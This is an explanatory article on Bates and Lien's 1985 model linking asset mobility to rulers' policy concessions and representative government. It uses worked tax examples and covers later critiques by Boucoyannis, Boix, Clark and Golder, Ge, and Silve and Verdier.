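# Bates and Lien's 1985 model of taxation, asset mobility and representative government

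## The puzzle of why rulers shared power with taxpayers

In 1985 the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien published a short formal article on taxation and the origins of representative government. They wanted to explain why rulers who could apparently take money by force would ask for it instead. In much of Western Europe, kings who had soldiers and tax collectors came to ask assemblies of their subjects for money, and in return let those subjects influence how they governed.

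Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a ruler can raise more revenue by bargaining with taxpayers than by force. The ruler moves policy toward what the owners of taxable assets prefer, and they become more willing to pay. The more easily owners can move their assets, the better the terms they may get. The ruler in this account need not be generous or believe in anyone's rights. He bargains because he wants money, and force is a poor way of getting it from people who can leave or hide what they own.

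The article appeared in *Politics & Society*, volume 14, number 1, pages 53 to 70. It is also social science working paper 567 of the California Institute of Technology, where Bates had taught since finishing his doctorate in 1969. He moved to Duke University in 1985 and to Harvard in 1993. The National Academy of Sciences describes him as a scholar of the political economy of development, with field work in Zambia, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. That background may explain why the article moves from European parliaments to urban politics and developing countries.

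### A landowner and a merchant facing the same tax

Suppose a king needs money for a war and raises his tax on wealth. Two of his subjects each own property worth 1,000 pounds. One owns an estate, and the other is a merchant who holds cloth, coin and credit with partners abroad. The *tax base* is the assets, income or activity that a government taxes, which here means the estate and the merchant's holdings.

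*Asset mobility* means how easily owners can move, hide or withdraw an asset to avoid a tax or a policy. A landowner cannot move his fields or hide them from the tax assessor, but a merchant can ship his cloth to another port, bury his coin, or stop trading for a season.

Economists measure this response by the *elasticity of the tax base*, the percentage by which the base shrinks when the tax on it rises by one percent. Suppose a landowner's estate and a merchant's stock are each worth 1,000 pounds, and the king raises the tax on both by a tenth, from 10 percent to 11 percent. The estate does not shrink (its elasticity is zero), so the landowner pays 110 pounds instead of 100. If the merchant's stock has an elasticity of 2, it shrinks by 20 percent, to 800 pounds, and the king collects 88 pounds from him, 12 fewer than before. With an elasticity of one half, the stock would shrink only to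 950 pounds and the king would collect 104.50 pounds, less than half the gain he makes from the land.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman took two terms from his earlier book on firms and other organizations and applied them to governments. *Exit* here means taking oneself or one's assets out of the government's reach. *Voice* means trying to change policy by petition, protest, bargaining or vote. Both men in the example can use voice, but only the merchant can back it with a believable threat of exit.

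Now suppose the war would close the merchant's best market. The king might call off the war to keep the merchant's stock, and the taxes on it, inside the kingdom. That would be a *policy concession*, a change in public policy toward what a group of taxpayers wants, made to keep its taxes coming. *Representation*, which requires more of the king, is a standing institution through which chosen delegates consent to taxes and policy. It need not involve a wide franchise.

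### Movable wealth as a check on rulers

The idea that movable wealth restrains governments is much older than 1985, and Hirschman's essay traces its history. Silve and Verdier (2023), in *The Dynastic Transmission of Power, Exit Options and the Coevolution of Rent-Seeking Elites*, cite both that essay and Bates and Lien's article for the claim that exit can constrain arbitrary government. They add that political economists have studied exit far less than voice.

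James Harrington drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Oceana* (1656), which explained forms of government by the distribution of land. When critics complained that he had left out money, he replied with an image from falconry, in which land is tied to its perch and money is the quickest to take flight. He thought no bank could therefore keep an army in the field, whereas an estate could feed men who stayed put. His point applies to the landowner in the example, whose fields cannot leave but can support armed followers. A king has to reckon with those followers whether or not anyone threatens to leave.

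By the middle of the eighteenth century, several writers welcomed the ability of money to cross borders. Montesquieu put his hopes in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, which let traders move wealth abroad without carrying coin. Hirschman quotes him as holding that rulers had to govern more wisely than they might have intended once such bills were in use, because sudden seizures of property no longer worked. Sir James Steuart made the argument more general in 1767, writing that a statesman loses control over private wealth as it grows, so he must use "art and address" as well as authority. Turgot, the French economist and minister, expected emigration to America to have the same effect on European governments.

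David Hume was less optimistic about one kind of movable property, the public debt. Its holders could draw their income anywhere in the world and, he wrote, had no connection with the state. He predicted despotism if England let the debt grow without limit, but he had only praise for the mobile wealth from trade and industry.

Adam Smith gave the fullest account of the mechanism when he explained why governments find capital harder to tax than land. He observed that a landowner cannot hide the size and value of his estate, but the amount of a man's capital is almost always secret, and no people would tolerate the inquisition needed to discover it. Capital can also be moved, unlike land, and its owner, "properly a citizen of the world", will take it elsewhere if a government presses him too hard. Smith added that because capital employs labor and cultivates land, its departure stops the industry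 it supported and dries up other sources of revenue. In the example, the king who drives out the merchant may lose the weavers' taxes along with the merchant's 100 pounds. Smith reported that governments that tried to tax capital had settled for a very loose estimate of it.

In Smith's account, the ruler taxes owners of capital leniently, and in Montesquieu's, the ruler treats traders more carefully, but in both the ruler still decides alone. None of these writers explains why a ruler would share power with a parliament. Bates and Lien set out to connect movable wealth to control over policy.

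Hirschman doubted whether exit was still a blessing. By 1978 capital moved between countries far more easily than in Smith's day, and its owners often moved it when a government proposed to tax the privileges of the rich or to spread the gains from growth more evenly. Capital flight, or the threat of it, could make such reforms costly or stop them. He expected the largest and most powerful countries to suffer less, because owners there felt they had nowhere else to go. They would turn instead to voice, trying to sway public opinion and policy, and would also accept some reforms.

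That last prediction seems to conflict with the 1985 argument. In Hirschman's essay, exit tends to crowd out voice. He describes bands in the forests of Central Brazil and Central Africa whose members leave when they quarrel, and concludes that political methods of settling disputes stay undeveloped where leaving is so easy. Bates and Lien's taxpayers, however, gain influence because they could leave. The two views can be reconciled by considering what a departure takes from those left behind. Hirschman suggests that when a quarrelsome member leaves a band, the others may well be glad he is gone. A king who needs a merchant's taxes, by contrast, has a reason to make him an offer before he goes. On this reading, exit strengthens voice as long as it remains a threat and the government badly needs what it would lose.

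### The rise of parliaments

The rise of parliaments in Western Europe motivated Bates and Lien's model. In the historical account behind such arguments, kings needed money, usually for war, but other people controlled the resources. The kings could not simply take enough, so they bargained for it, granting rights and a share in decisions in return. As trade grew, more of the taxable wealth took a form that owners could move or hide, which strengthened their bargaining position.

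Writers most often cite seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings tried to raise money without Parliament's agreement, through new customs charges, forced loans and the sale of monopolies. Civil war broke out in 1642. After a second upheaval in 1688, Parliament had much firmer control over revenue, and the state then collected more tax than before. In Russia, by contrast, rulers gave landed nobles power over the peasantry in return for help in raising revenue, and the peasants, who could neither move nor effectively resist, paid without gaining any say.

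The pattern fits the argument but doesn't prove it. War, commerce, taxes and assemblies often grew up together, so the sequence of events alone cannot show that owners' ability to leave led rulers to share power. Some scholars reject this explanation outright. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong enough to compel and to tax. Bates and Lien used the history to inspire their model, which requires less evidence than testing the model against that history.

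In a later essay, *The Economics of Transitions Democracy*, Bates returns to the "revenue imperative" in the creation of democracy and extends the logic beyond kings. He writes that the sovereign on one side of the bargain was most likely a monarch in earlier periods and is typically a political party today.

### Marxist themes and neoclassical tools

In the abstract of their working paper, Bates and Lien say they want to use the techniques of "neo-classical" economics to explore themes that Marxist writers had developed most clearly. This aim was unusual, since scholars in the two traditions seldom worked together. Marxist writers on the state ask how the owners of capital come to control public policy, and which "fraction" of them does so. A fraction is a part of the propertied class with its own interests, such as landowners or bankers. Neoclassical economists start from individuals who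 choose the best option open to them, and work out the combined effect of those choices.

Combining them gives a mechanism for a claim that can otherwise sound like a conspiracy theory. Each owner decides separately where to keep his assets, and the government, which needs revenue, foresees those decisions and adjusts its policy. A merchant does not have to bribe a minister, join a faction or even know the other merchants. Bates and Lien write in their abstract that economic agents differ in their ability to "employ the market to defect" from the state that taxes them, and they aim to identify exactly what those differences depend on.

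Bates and Lien also promise insight into both the origins and the limitations of democracy, and the limitations deserve as much attention as the origins. A government that defers to the owners of mobile assets does not necessarily defer to the majority. Montesquieu saw the ability to move assets restrain despots, while Hirschman saw it restrain reformers. A merchant can use it to talk a king out of a ruinous war, and a rich family can use it to block a land reform by moving its savings abroad.

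### A lower tax, a concession and an institution

Accounts of tax bargaining often run together three things that a taxpayer might win, and the merchant's case helps to pull them apart.

The king could put the merchant's rate back to 10 percent, which would let the merchant keep more of his money but give him no more influence than before. The capitalists Smith described, who were loosely assessed for tax, were in this position.

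Or the king could keep the rate at 11 percent and call off the war. The merchant may think this policy concession is worth the extra tax. The two need not meet, since a king who can guess what the merchant will do may change course unprompted. But the king still makes the decision, and he can start the war when his treasury is full again.

A representative institution gives taxpayers a say in taxation. If the king must put his next tax to an assembly of delegates, taxpayers have leverage over him that can outlast his current shortage of money and perhaps his reign. They do not necessarily pay less, however. Boucoyannis reports that rulers whose subjects consented through established institutions historically collected more tax per head. In her account of the maltolt, an English tax on wool, opponents in Parliament won its abolition at the end of the thirteenth century, but the crown brought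 it back in 1303. After some forty more years of dispute, Parliament had failed to get rid of the tax and settled for consenting to it.

In the abstract of the published article, Bates and Lien say that governments may defer to citizens' policy preferences. Such deference is a concession, but the article's title refers to representative government. Explaining that requires explaining why a ruler would limit his own power when he could grant favors one at a time, and why a merchant who can already leave would want an assembly. Boucoyannis notes that local haggling over taxes was common in European history, while a representative system covering a whole state was rare. In the main European cases, representative institutions came centuries before universal suffrage, so a merchant might have a delegate long before the porters who carried his cloth could vote.

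## The 1985 model, step by step

In Bates and Lien's model, a government wants to raise revenue by taxing assets that citizens own. The citizens care about both how much tax they pay and what policies the government chooses. Because they care about policy, the government has reason to offer policy concessions to owners who might otherwise move their assets out of its reach.

The model starts with a government that needs more money than its existing taxes bring in. Bates and Lien then predict how the new tax burden falls on different owners and which of them come to control public policy.

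Simple accounting shows why asset mobility can improve an owner's terms. Let t₁ and t₂ be the tax rates on merchants and landowners, and let B₁ and B₂ be the assets each group leaves open to tax.

Revenue = t₁B₁ + t₂B₂

Suppose the king changes a policy in the merchants' favor without changing the tax rates. If the change keeps an extra 50 pounds of merchants' stock in the kingdom and drives out 20 pounds of landowners' wealth, he gains t₁ × 50 in tax revenue and loses t₂ × 20. If the landowners' estates would stay in the kingdom whatever he did, he loses no revenue by ignoring the landowners, however rich they are. He can also ignore a merchant who would keep trading under any policy.

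*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) retells Bates and Lien's account of seventeenth-century England. In that account, economic power was passing from large landholders, whose crops the crown could easily count, to wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose holdings were harder to count. Wealth that owners can hide counts as mobile, so mobility depends partly on how well the tax collector can find it. Better records would have made the merchants' wealth less mobile even if none of it had moved.

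### Cities, oil wells and the limits of democracy

Bates and Lien extend the model from national parliaments to city politics and to developing countries. The model suits cities because a firm that dislikes a city's taxes or its council can move a few miles to a suburb and keep its customers and most of its staff. A seventeenth-century merchant might have had to start again in a foreign port. A corner shop that depends on customers from its street cannot move. The model therefore implies that a council short of money should listen to the firm, even if the shopkeepers have more votes.

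In many developing countries, the most valuable taxable assets cannot move. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness*, explains why owners of oil and copper operations are so exposed to taxation. Wells and mines are fixed, and they need huge investments that owners will not abandon before recovering their costs. Officials can easily monitor output, and profits are so large that companies stay even under very high taxes. By 1970, Venezuela was taking 78 percent of foreign oil firms' profits. A government with such income has little reason to make concessions to oil companies, and even less to make them to anyone else.

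Mexico between 1876 and 1929 illustrates the limits of democracy under such a bargain. Clark and colleagues describe Mexican governments that responded to the technologically sophisticated sectors, where people had skills they could use elsewhere, but preyed on the general population.

*Democratic spillovers*, by Silve, clarifies the model's limits by comparing Europe and Latin America. In both regions, greater capital mobility brought lower taxes on capital, safer property and better enforcement of contracts. Democracy followed only where representative bodies represented the owners of the more mobile asset, a condition that Silve thinks Bates and Lien had already hinted at. In Latin America, such a body would have represented too many other people, so owners of mobile capital distrusted it and cultivated informal ties with governments instead. These owners got much of what they wanted without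 an assembly, which is awkward for a theory of representative government.

### What the bargain depends on

The bargain requires a government that needs the money, owners who respond to both tax and policy, somewhere for their assets to go, and a promise the government will keep. Clark and colleagues, and also Wiens, use a small game that helps show what happens when one of these conditions is missing. The game is not Bates and Lien's, and it deals only with the tax rate.

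Suppose a merchant earns 100 pounds a year in the kingdom and pays 10 percent of it in tax. The king is considering raising the tax to 50 percent. The merchant can pay, protest at some cost, or move his business abroad, where he would keep 60 pounds a year after tax. He would keep only 50 pounds at home under the higher tax, so he would leave. Moving takes a year, so the king would collect the higher tax once before the merchant left. The king must therefore choose between 50 pounds once and 10 pounds every year.

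His choice depends on his discount factor, δ, which is how much a pound next year is worth to him today. With τL for the low tax rate and τH for the high one, he keeps the tax low if

δ ≥ 1 − τL/τH

Here the threshold is 0.8, so a king who values next year's pound at four-fifths of a pound or more leaves the merchant alone.

If the king does not need the merchant's future taxes, the merchant's threat to leave gives him no influence, even if it is credible. A king who owns a silver mine, for example, can let him go. Clark and colleagues stress that a credible exit is necessary for influence but not sufficient, because a government that does not depend on a group never gives way to it. The need for revenue also has to last. A king who will lose his throne this winter unless he pays his army cares little about next year's revenue, so he takes the 50. This is a difficulty for the historical story,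 in which wars drive kings to bargain, because a king who needs money desperately enough for a war has reason to seize it instead.

A merchant with no better option abroad pays the tax. If he could clear only 45 pounds there, he would stay and hand over 50. He would not protest either, because the king would ignore him and protesting would leave him worse off. An observer could mistake his silence for contentment. Clark and colleagues note that East Germans seemed loyal until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once they could leave, they protested in the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin.

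A mediocre alternative protects an owner only against very high taxes. The merchant who could clear 60 pounds abroad would stay at any tax rate up to 40 percent, so a king free to set the rate could quadruple the merchant's tax without losing him.

Owners must also care enough about policy to move their assets over it. If merchants leave over taxes but keep trading through any war, calling off the war won't keep their cloth in the kingdom, so a king who wants their money will lower their taxes instead. If they leave over the war but tolerate high taxes, he will give them peace and tax them heavily. This limits what exit can achieve even for very mobile owners. A merchant may move his stock because of a closed port, but he is less likely to move it because of how the king treats the poor, so the king can ignore his views on that.

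Finally, the king has to keep his word. He can promise a 10 percent tax and demand 50 once the merchant's stock is in the warehouse. Wiens points out that supporters who foresee this will discount the offer, and suggests that rulers accept institutions that limit them to make their promises believable. That would explain why a ruler would give up power when he could grant favors one at a time. But the game itself explains only the tax rate. Wiens argues for the institution separately, so the equations do not cover the step from concession to representation.

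Without a binding promise, taxes and investment may never settle. In the model in *Finders, Keepers?* (Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem, 2016), natural resource taxes and investment in resources rise and fall in cycles because governments cannot commit to future taxes and firms cannot credibly threaten to stay away for good.

The need for a promise also varies with mobility. A merchant who can leave within a week risks little if the king cheats him, and could do without a parliament. An owner about to invest in a mill or a mine risks much more, because he cannot move his money once he has invested it. He has the strongest reason to want a lasting guarantee, but he can bargain for one only before he builds.

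### A worked example with two groups

The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not Bates and Lien's own model. Two groups own 100 units of assets each, and one group can move its assets much more easily than the other. Policy, x, can take any value from 0 to 1. The mobile owners want x = 1, which might mean peace, and the fixed owners want x = 0, which might mean war. Each group leaves this much open to tax:

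Taxable assets = 100 × [1 − e(t + (x − ideal)²/4)]

Here t is the levy, as a share of each taxable unit, and "ideal" is the policy the group wants. Because the gap between policy and ideal is squared, owners barely mind a small departure from what they want and mind a large one much more. The number e measures how readily they withdraw assets when tax or policy displeases them. It is 1.5 for the mobile group and 0.5 for the fixed group. (It is not itself the elasticity of the tax base, which also depends on the levy and the policy.)

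Suppose first that the king must charge everyone the same levy. He collects the most, about 45.4 units, by setting policy at 0.75 and the levy at about 0.48. If he kept policy at 0.5, halfway between the groups, and chose the levy that raised the most revenue there, he would collect 43.9 units.

Policy moves toward the mobile owners because they react more strongly to it. With the levy unchanged, moving policy from 0.5 to 0.75 brings back about 7 units of mobile assets and drives away about 4 units of fixed ones. The king stops at 0.75 because beyond that point he loses more by annoying the fixed owners than he gains by pleasing the mobile ones. Moving to 1 would put him back at 43.9.

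With a common levy, each group's influence on policy is proportional to its assets multiplied by e. Policy settles at the mobile group's share of that influence, which is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. If the fixed owners had 300 units instead of 100, the two groups would have equal influence and policy would return to the middle. Enough wealth can therefore make up for low mobility, as long as that wealth responds to the levy at all.

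The king gains only 1.5 units by conceding, or about 3 percent of revenue. If he badly wanted his war, he might give up that gain to fight it. Mobility gives him a reason to concede, but his own preferences could easily outweigh it.

### When mobility earns tax relief instead of influence

If the king can tax each group at its own rate, he taxes the mobile owners at about 0.30 and the fixed owners at about 0.97, and sets policy at about 0.48. The mobile owners get a much lower tax rate, but policy is now slightly closer to the fixed owners' preference than to their own.

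| | Policy | Levy on mobile owners | Levy on fixed owners | Mobile owners pay | Fixed owners pay | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One levy, policy held halfway | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 9.5 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| One levy, best policy for revenue | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 12.5 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Separate levies, best policy for revenue | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 13.5 | 47.2 | 60.6 |

(Rounding explains why the last row does not quite add up.)

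When the king sets the levies separately, he raises each one until the elasticity of that group's base reaches one, because raising it further would bring in less revenue. The mobile owners are still three times as ready to withdraw a unit in response to policy, but each unit they withdraw now costs him less than a third as much tax. These two effects almost cancel, so the mobile owners keep little of their advantage in influencing policy. Under the common levy, the elasticity of their base was about 2.7. The king would have liked to cut their tax but couldn't without cutting everyone's, so he offered them policy concessions instead.

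The mobile owners do better under separate levies, even though they lose influence. Their burden, which is the tax plus the policy term in the formula, falls from 0.49 to 0.37, while the fixed owners' burden rises from 0.62 to 1.03. A uniform tax rate therefore protects the fixed owners' property, but it also leaves them with a policy further from the one they want.

A revenue-seeking king would drop such a rule if he could, since separate levies bring him a third more money. Governments that care about their citizens' welfare may also favor different rates. *The Taxation of Commodities* sets out the standard result that well-chosen differential taxes can raise the same revenue as an equal tax on every taxable good while doing less damage to welfare.

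But law or custom often stops a government from taxing each group at the most profitable rate. Suppose custom forbids the king to take more than half from the fixed owners but lets him set the mobile owners' levy freely. He then charges the mobile owners about 0.32 and moves policy to about 0.66. The mobile owners now get both a lower tax and more influence. The king cannot collect more from the fixed owners by raising their levy, and he would lose less tax than before if they withdrew assets in anger.

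How much a government can collect from a group may also matter more than how easily the group can leave. According to a review of Scott Gehlbach's *Representation through Taxation* (2008), Gehlbach argues that postcommunist governments in the 1990s promoted the sectors that were easiest to tax. In the 1985 model, the king values assets that stay only for the tax they yield, so he gains little from making concessions to a sector that hides most of its income, however mobile it is.

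Bates and Lien's results cover both the division of the tax burden and control over policy, and they are stated in terms that apply whether the king sets one levy or two. Even under a common levy, the burden is uneven because the mobile owners withdraw more of what they own. Their claim that mobility can improve an owner's terms also holds in the example under either arrangement. Mobility alone is not enough for their stronger claim, that some owners can gain control over policy. In the example, mobile owners gain extra influence only when something keeps the king from setting each group's tax at the rate that would bring him the most money.

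## How later models and historical research tested the argument

In the 1985 model, the ruler is the only threat to owners of wealth. Once a wide franchise became possible, a poor majority could also vote to tax the rich, and rich families who expected this had a reason to keep an autocrat in power.

The political scientist Carles Boix built a theory of democracy around that fear in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). In the book's second chapter, *Empirical Evidence*, he argues that the distribution of income and the mobility of assets determine a country's type of government in the long run. He often describes mobility in terms of *asset specificity*, how much value an asset loses when moved to another place or use. A copper mine, for example, is much more specific than a bank deposit. Where incomes are fairly equal, the poor demand little redistribution and the rich can tolerate the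 taxes. Where assets are not very specific, voters cannot easily expropriate them, so their owners can accept democracy. Boix expects intense class conflict in very unequal countries whose wealth cannot move.

In Bates and Lien's model, a merchant uses the mobility of his wealth to win a say from a king, while in Boix's, a rich family uses it to protect itself after other people have won a say. Both theories predict that mobile wealth and representative government will appear together, so finding them together does not show which theory is right. In Boix's version, the rich accept democracy partly because it cannot take much from them, which is close to what worried Hirschman.

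Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, tested how financial openness changes the link between inequality and democracy. Using a panel of countries after the Second World War, they compared autocracies that were open to international finance with those that were closed. Among the closed autocracies, democracy was most likely at middling levels of inequality. A common explanation is that the poor have little to gain from democracy in a very equal country, and the rich have too much to lose in a very unequal one. Among the open autocracies, more unequal countries were more likely to democratize.

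Freeman and Quinn argue that financial openness lets local elites spread their wealth across many countries, which leaves them with less at stake at home and makes it harder for them to act together against democracy. They argue that even landowners become less tied to their country, because openness changes how they use their land and lets foreigners buy it.

The finding fits Boix's argument better than Bates and Lien's, since it concerns elites who stop resisting democracy rather than rulers who trade influence for revenue. It also has a common weakness in that governments choose whether to open their financial systems, and a regime that is already relaxing its control may open its markets and its politics for the same reasons.

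### Medieval England and the power to compel

Boucoyannis disputes the argument's historical account. In her "compellence" model, English kings ordered people to attend parliament rather than conceding it to those whose money they needed. Parliament became a lasting institution because the kings were strong enough to enforce attendance.

Magna Carta supports the bargaining argument only in part. King John, desperate for funds after losing a war in France, granted rights to rebel barons in 1215, but only two of the charter's sixty-three articles concerned taxation, and later reissues left both out. Most of the others dealt with courts, property rights and administration. The barons held their land from the Crown and needed royal courts to settle who possessed and inherited it. They had also endured almost two decades of what Boucoyannis describes as extortionate demands. A count of articles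 cannot show how much each one mattered to the barons, but the reissues suggest that consent to taxation was not a lasting part of the settlement.

The king summoned great nobles personally, and they faced penalties if they stayed away. He ordered counties and towns to send delegates with full legal power to bind the people who sent them. This practice came from Roman law, in which an agent could commit his principal in court. It suited the king, because a town could not later refuse a tax to which its own delegate had agreed. The communities paid for their delegates, and a knight could cost double the daily wage for military service. Few early delegates served again. By the early 1400s seats had become so attractive that Parliament passed laws to stop outsiders from taking them.

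Attendance records are her most direct evidence against a story centered on merchants. Representatives of the counties and towns, the Commons, attended only six of fifty parliaments between 1258 and 1286, thirteen of thirty-four between 1290 and 1310, and seventeen of nineteen between 1311 and 1327. They did not attend every parliament until after that. A king might have made policy concessions to merchants without inviting them, but that would not explain why there was a parliament.

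Towns on the Continent had seats in assemblies much earlier. City representatives were active in León from the late 1180s, and 130 towns sent delegates to the assembly of Castile-León in 1295. Boucoyannis thinks rulers there turned to towns because they were too weak to tax the nobility. The towns could not resist the crown alone, and the assemblies eventually lost their central place in government. In England the nobles paid taxes, so they had a reason to attend parliament and try to limit what the king took.

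France is Boucoyannis's main case of hard bargaining that did not produce lasting representative government. French assemblies resisted giving their delegates full powers, insisted that a tax end when the war did, and sometimes got refunds if the war never came. In 1355 they demanded regular meetings and control over how the government collected and spent taxes, but the agreement collapsed when the nobility did not comply. No Estates-General, the assembly for the whole kingdom, met between 1614 and 1789. Boucoyannis quotes the historian Joseph Strayer, who wrote that the English state could match the French "man for man" and "pound for pound" in the 1290s. England had less than a fifth of France's population and less than a quarter of its wealth.

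Some of the English record is harder to fit to Boucoyannis's account. The barons refused all ten grants that Henry III requested after 1237, which looks much like bargaining. She answers that Henry had already forced large sums out of them by other means. By 1400 Parliament had also responded to demands for taxes by asking kings forty times to reconfirm Magna Carta. She takes the repetition as proof that kings kept breaking their promises. That seems right, but kings who could compel payment would not have needed to keep making those promises.

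She does allow that bargaining may be key once an institution exists, when people are fighting over its survival, membership and powers. She also says that the revolution of 1688 extended rights to broader groups, especially under the influence of the rising merchant classes. Her account is therefore compatible with a role for Bates and Lien's seventeenth-century merchants, who were bargaining through a parliament that was already some four centuries old. Their mobility may help explain how Parliament gained control over policy, but not how it originated.

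### When a threat to leave works

The tax game in the previous section is one application of a more general game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, which shows when a threat to leave changes what a government does.

Suppose the king has taken a trading privilege from a merchant. The privilege is worth 1, which stands for 100 pounds. The merchant can leave, protest, or stay and say nothing. If he protests, the king can give the privilege back or ignore him, and if the king ignores him, the merchant decides again whether to leave. Leaving is worth E to the merchant (30 pounds), protesting costs him c (20 pounds), and keeping the merchant is worth L to the king (150 pounds). The amounts in brackets are invented.

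| What happens | Merchant gets | King gets |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant leaves at once | E (30) | 1 (100) |
| Merchant stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L (250) |
| Merchant protests, king gives way | 1 − c (80) | L (150) |
| Merchant protests, king ignores him, merchant leaves | E − c (10) | 1 (100) |
| Merchant protests, king ignores him, merchant stays | −c (−20) | 1 + L (250) |

Solving the game starts with the last move. A merchant whom the king has ignored leaves if E is greater than 0, because he has paid for the protest whether he leaves or stays. His threat to leave is credible only under this condition. The king, knowing that the merchant would leave, gives way because he gets 150 pounds by doing so and 100 by ignoring him. The merchant can foresee this, so he protests and ends up with 80 pounds instead of the 30 he would get by leaving.

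If the merchant is worth only 80 pounds to the king, his threat to leave is just as credible, but the king would rather keep the 100 pounds and lose him. The king gives way only if L is greater than 1, meaning he values the merchant's staying more than the money he took. Clark and colleagues call such a government dependent. State dependence in this sense is how much a government needs what a particular group supplies, so a government can depend on one group and not at all on another.

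A very good alternative abroad can also stop a merchant from using his influence. If leaving were worth 90 pounds, he would go at once, even though the king would have given way. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate instead of protesting.

In a longer version of the game, the king first decides whether to take the privilege. If he depends on the merchant and the merchant's threat is credible, he does not take it, so the merchant never has to protest. This makes power hard to observe. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of Sweden's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". A researcher who measured influence by counting protests or lobbying visits could miss the most influential people.

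Clark and colleagues say their results echo structural Marxist theories, in which capitalists quietly get the policies they want because every government needs their investment. As an example, they cite the crisis of 2008, when the US government rescued banks quickly but was slower to help carmakers, partly, they think, because finance could leave more easily. The difference may also have another explanation, since a failing bank can bring down other businesses much faster than a failing carmaker can.

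Their account of oil money fits Boucoyannis's point about timing. Oil revenue can prevent representative institutions from emerging, but it does not necessarily destroy those that already exist. Democracy was already established in Norway and Canada when the oil money arrived.

### The power of people who cannot leave

In Clark and colleagues' model, as in Bates and Lien's tax game, people who cannot leave have no influence. Hirschman had thought that voice mattered most where exit was difficult or impossible, and Clark and colleagues say he had the logic backwards. Bates and Lien had already distinguished their argument from that of his 1970 book.

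But Clark and colleagues assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together. Organizing takes time and effort, and each person would rather let others do it. Being unable to leave can make people more willing to organize. If a town raises the price of water fivefold, residents still have to drink it, and few can move away. They all share the same grievance, and longtime neighbors know whom to ask for help. If the rich families could buy their own wells, the protest would lose some of its most effective members.

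A government can also learn from protest. A ruler who wants taxes next year does not want to take the seed farmers need for the next crop, but he may not know how close he is to doing so. A small disturbance or a complaint from a local council can make him stop, even if nobody can leave or overthrow him. On this argument, governments respond well when exit is very easy and also when it is nearly impossible. They respond worst in between, when enough people leave to weaken the protest but too few to frighten the government.

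Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "exit." Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, including a vote against the government, so much of what trapped citizens can do would count as exit in their game. Bates and Lien's argument is about moving assets. The objection has force under that narrower meaning, because a population with no movable wealth may still get its way by organizing. But the objection remains theoretical and does not show how often trapped people manage to organize.

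### Why a government might favor firms that stay

Research on foreign investment includes a version of the idea that mobility protects owners. In the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971, a government promises a company low taxes if it builds a mine, but can break that promise once the company has built it.

Ge (2020), in *Curses or Blessings*, points out that a firm's promises are no more reliable than the government's. A firm that can leave easily may accept a tax break and leave anyway. He calls this the inverse credible commitment problem. A government that can afford only a few tax breaks may prefer to give them to firms that will stay.

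In his model, a government can charge each foreign firm a high or a low tax rate, and rival countries try to lure the firms away. If the government cares more about jobs and growth than about revenue, it always favors the least mobile firms. If it cares mainly about revenue, the outcome depends on how many rivals it has.

An invented example shows why. A steelworks and a trading firm each earn 100, and the government taxes each firm 25, or 15 with a tax break. When the government has few rivals, the break raises the steelworks' chance of staying from 98 to 99 percent and the trading firm's from 50 to 90 percent. The government expects to lose almost 10 by giving the break to the steelworks and to gain 1 by giving it to the trading firm. When it has many rivals, the break raises the steelworks' chance of staying from 40 to 80 percent and the trading firm's from 5 to 10 percent. The government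 then expects to gain 2 from the steelworks and 0.25 from the trading firm, so if it can afford only one break, it gives it to the steelworks.

Ge tested the idea using a change in Chinese tax law. From January 1, 2008, a single income tax rate of 25 percent applied to domestic and foreign firms, and local governments could no longer offer incentives to foreign firms alone. Because the new rules were unclear and some arrived more than a year late, local officials had unusual freedom to decide what each firm owed, and some canceled existing agreements.

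Ge compared wholly foreign-owned manufacturers before and after the change, leaving out those owned by investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan because of their closer ties to China. He treated firms with a larger share of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, as less mobile. In 2008 low-mobility firms paid on average about $42,000 less tax than high-mobility firms, after he allowed for profit, size, debt and other differences. He found no significant effect in the same comparison for 2005 to 2006 or for 2006 to 2007. The advantage was greater where more local leaders were competing for promotion, which he used as a sign of competition for investment. It was smaller under officials who were arrested for corruption between 2000 and 2015.

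The earlier years make it less likely that the two kinds of firm were already diverging. However, the law changed how officials calculated taxable income, and new rules on deductions could have helped firms with a lot of machinery even if no official meant to favor them. The study also covers only the first year of the new law, and it measures tax, not influence over policy. The result still fits poorly with a simple reading of Bates and Lien. An owner gains most when he would leave if the government treated him badly and stay if it treated him well, but very mobile owners can leave even when they are treated well.

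### Exit for everyone and exit for the elite

The models discussed so far mostly concern what an owner gains from his own ability to leave. Silve and Verdier study how a whole society is affected when some families can move their wealth and others cannot. In their 2023 model, families pass on "political capital", such as connections and influence, and those with enough of it form the elite, which sets taxes and divides the proceeds among its members. Everyone else pays the taxes and tries to leave their children enough political capital to join the elite.

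Each family has one unit of wealth, which earns 1 at home before tax and slightly less abroad. Moving wealth abroad also has a cost. The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which wealth earns 0.8 abroad and the elite is a tenth of the population.

| Who can easily move wealth abroad | Tax rate | Income of an ordinary family | Income of an elite family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 0.32 | 5.12 |
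| Everybody | 33% | 0.69 | 3.13 |
| Only the elite | 85% | 0.29 | 5.14 |

When everybody can move wealth, the elite has to cut the tax, and ordinary families' income more than doubles. These families can then invest more in their children's influence, and if the threshold for joining the elite is low enough, new families keep entering until the elite's special income disappears. When only the elite can move its wealth, its members send it abroad to escape the tax they set, then raise the tax on everyone else. In this example the elite barely gains, but ordinary families have less to pass on, so their children are less likely to join the elite.

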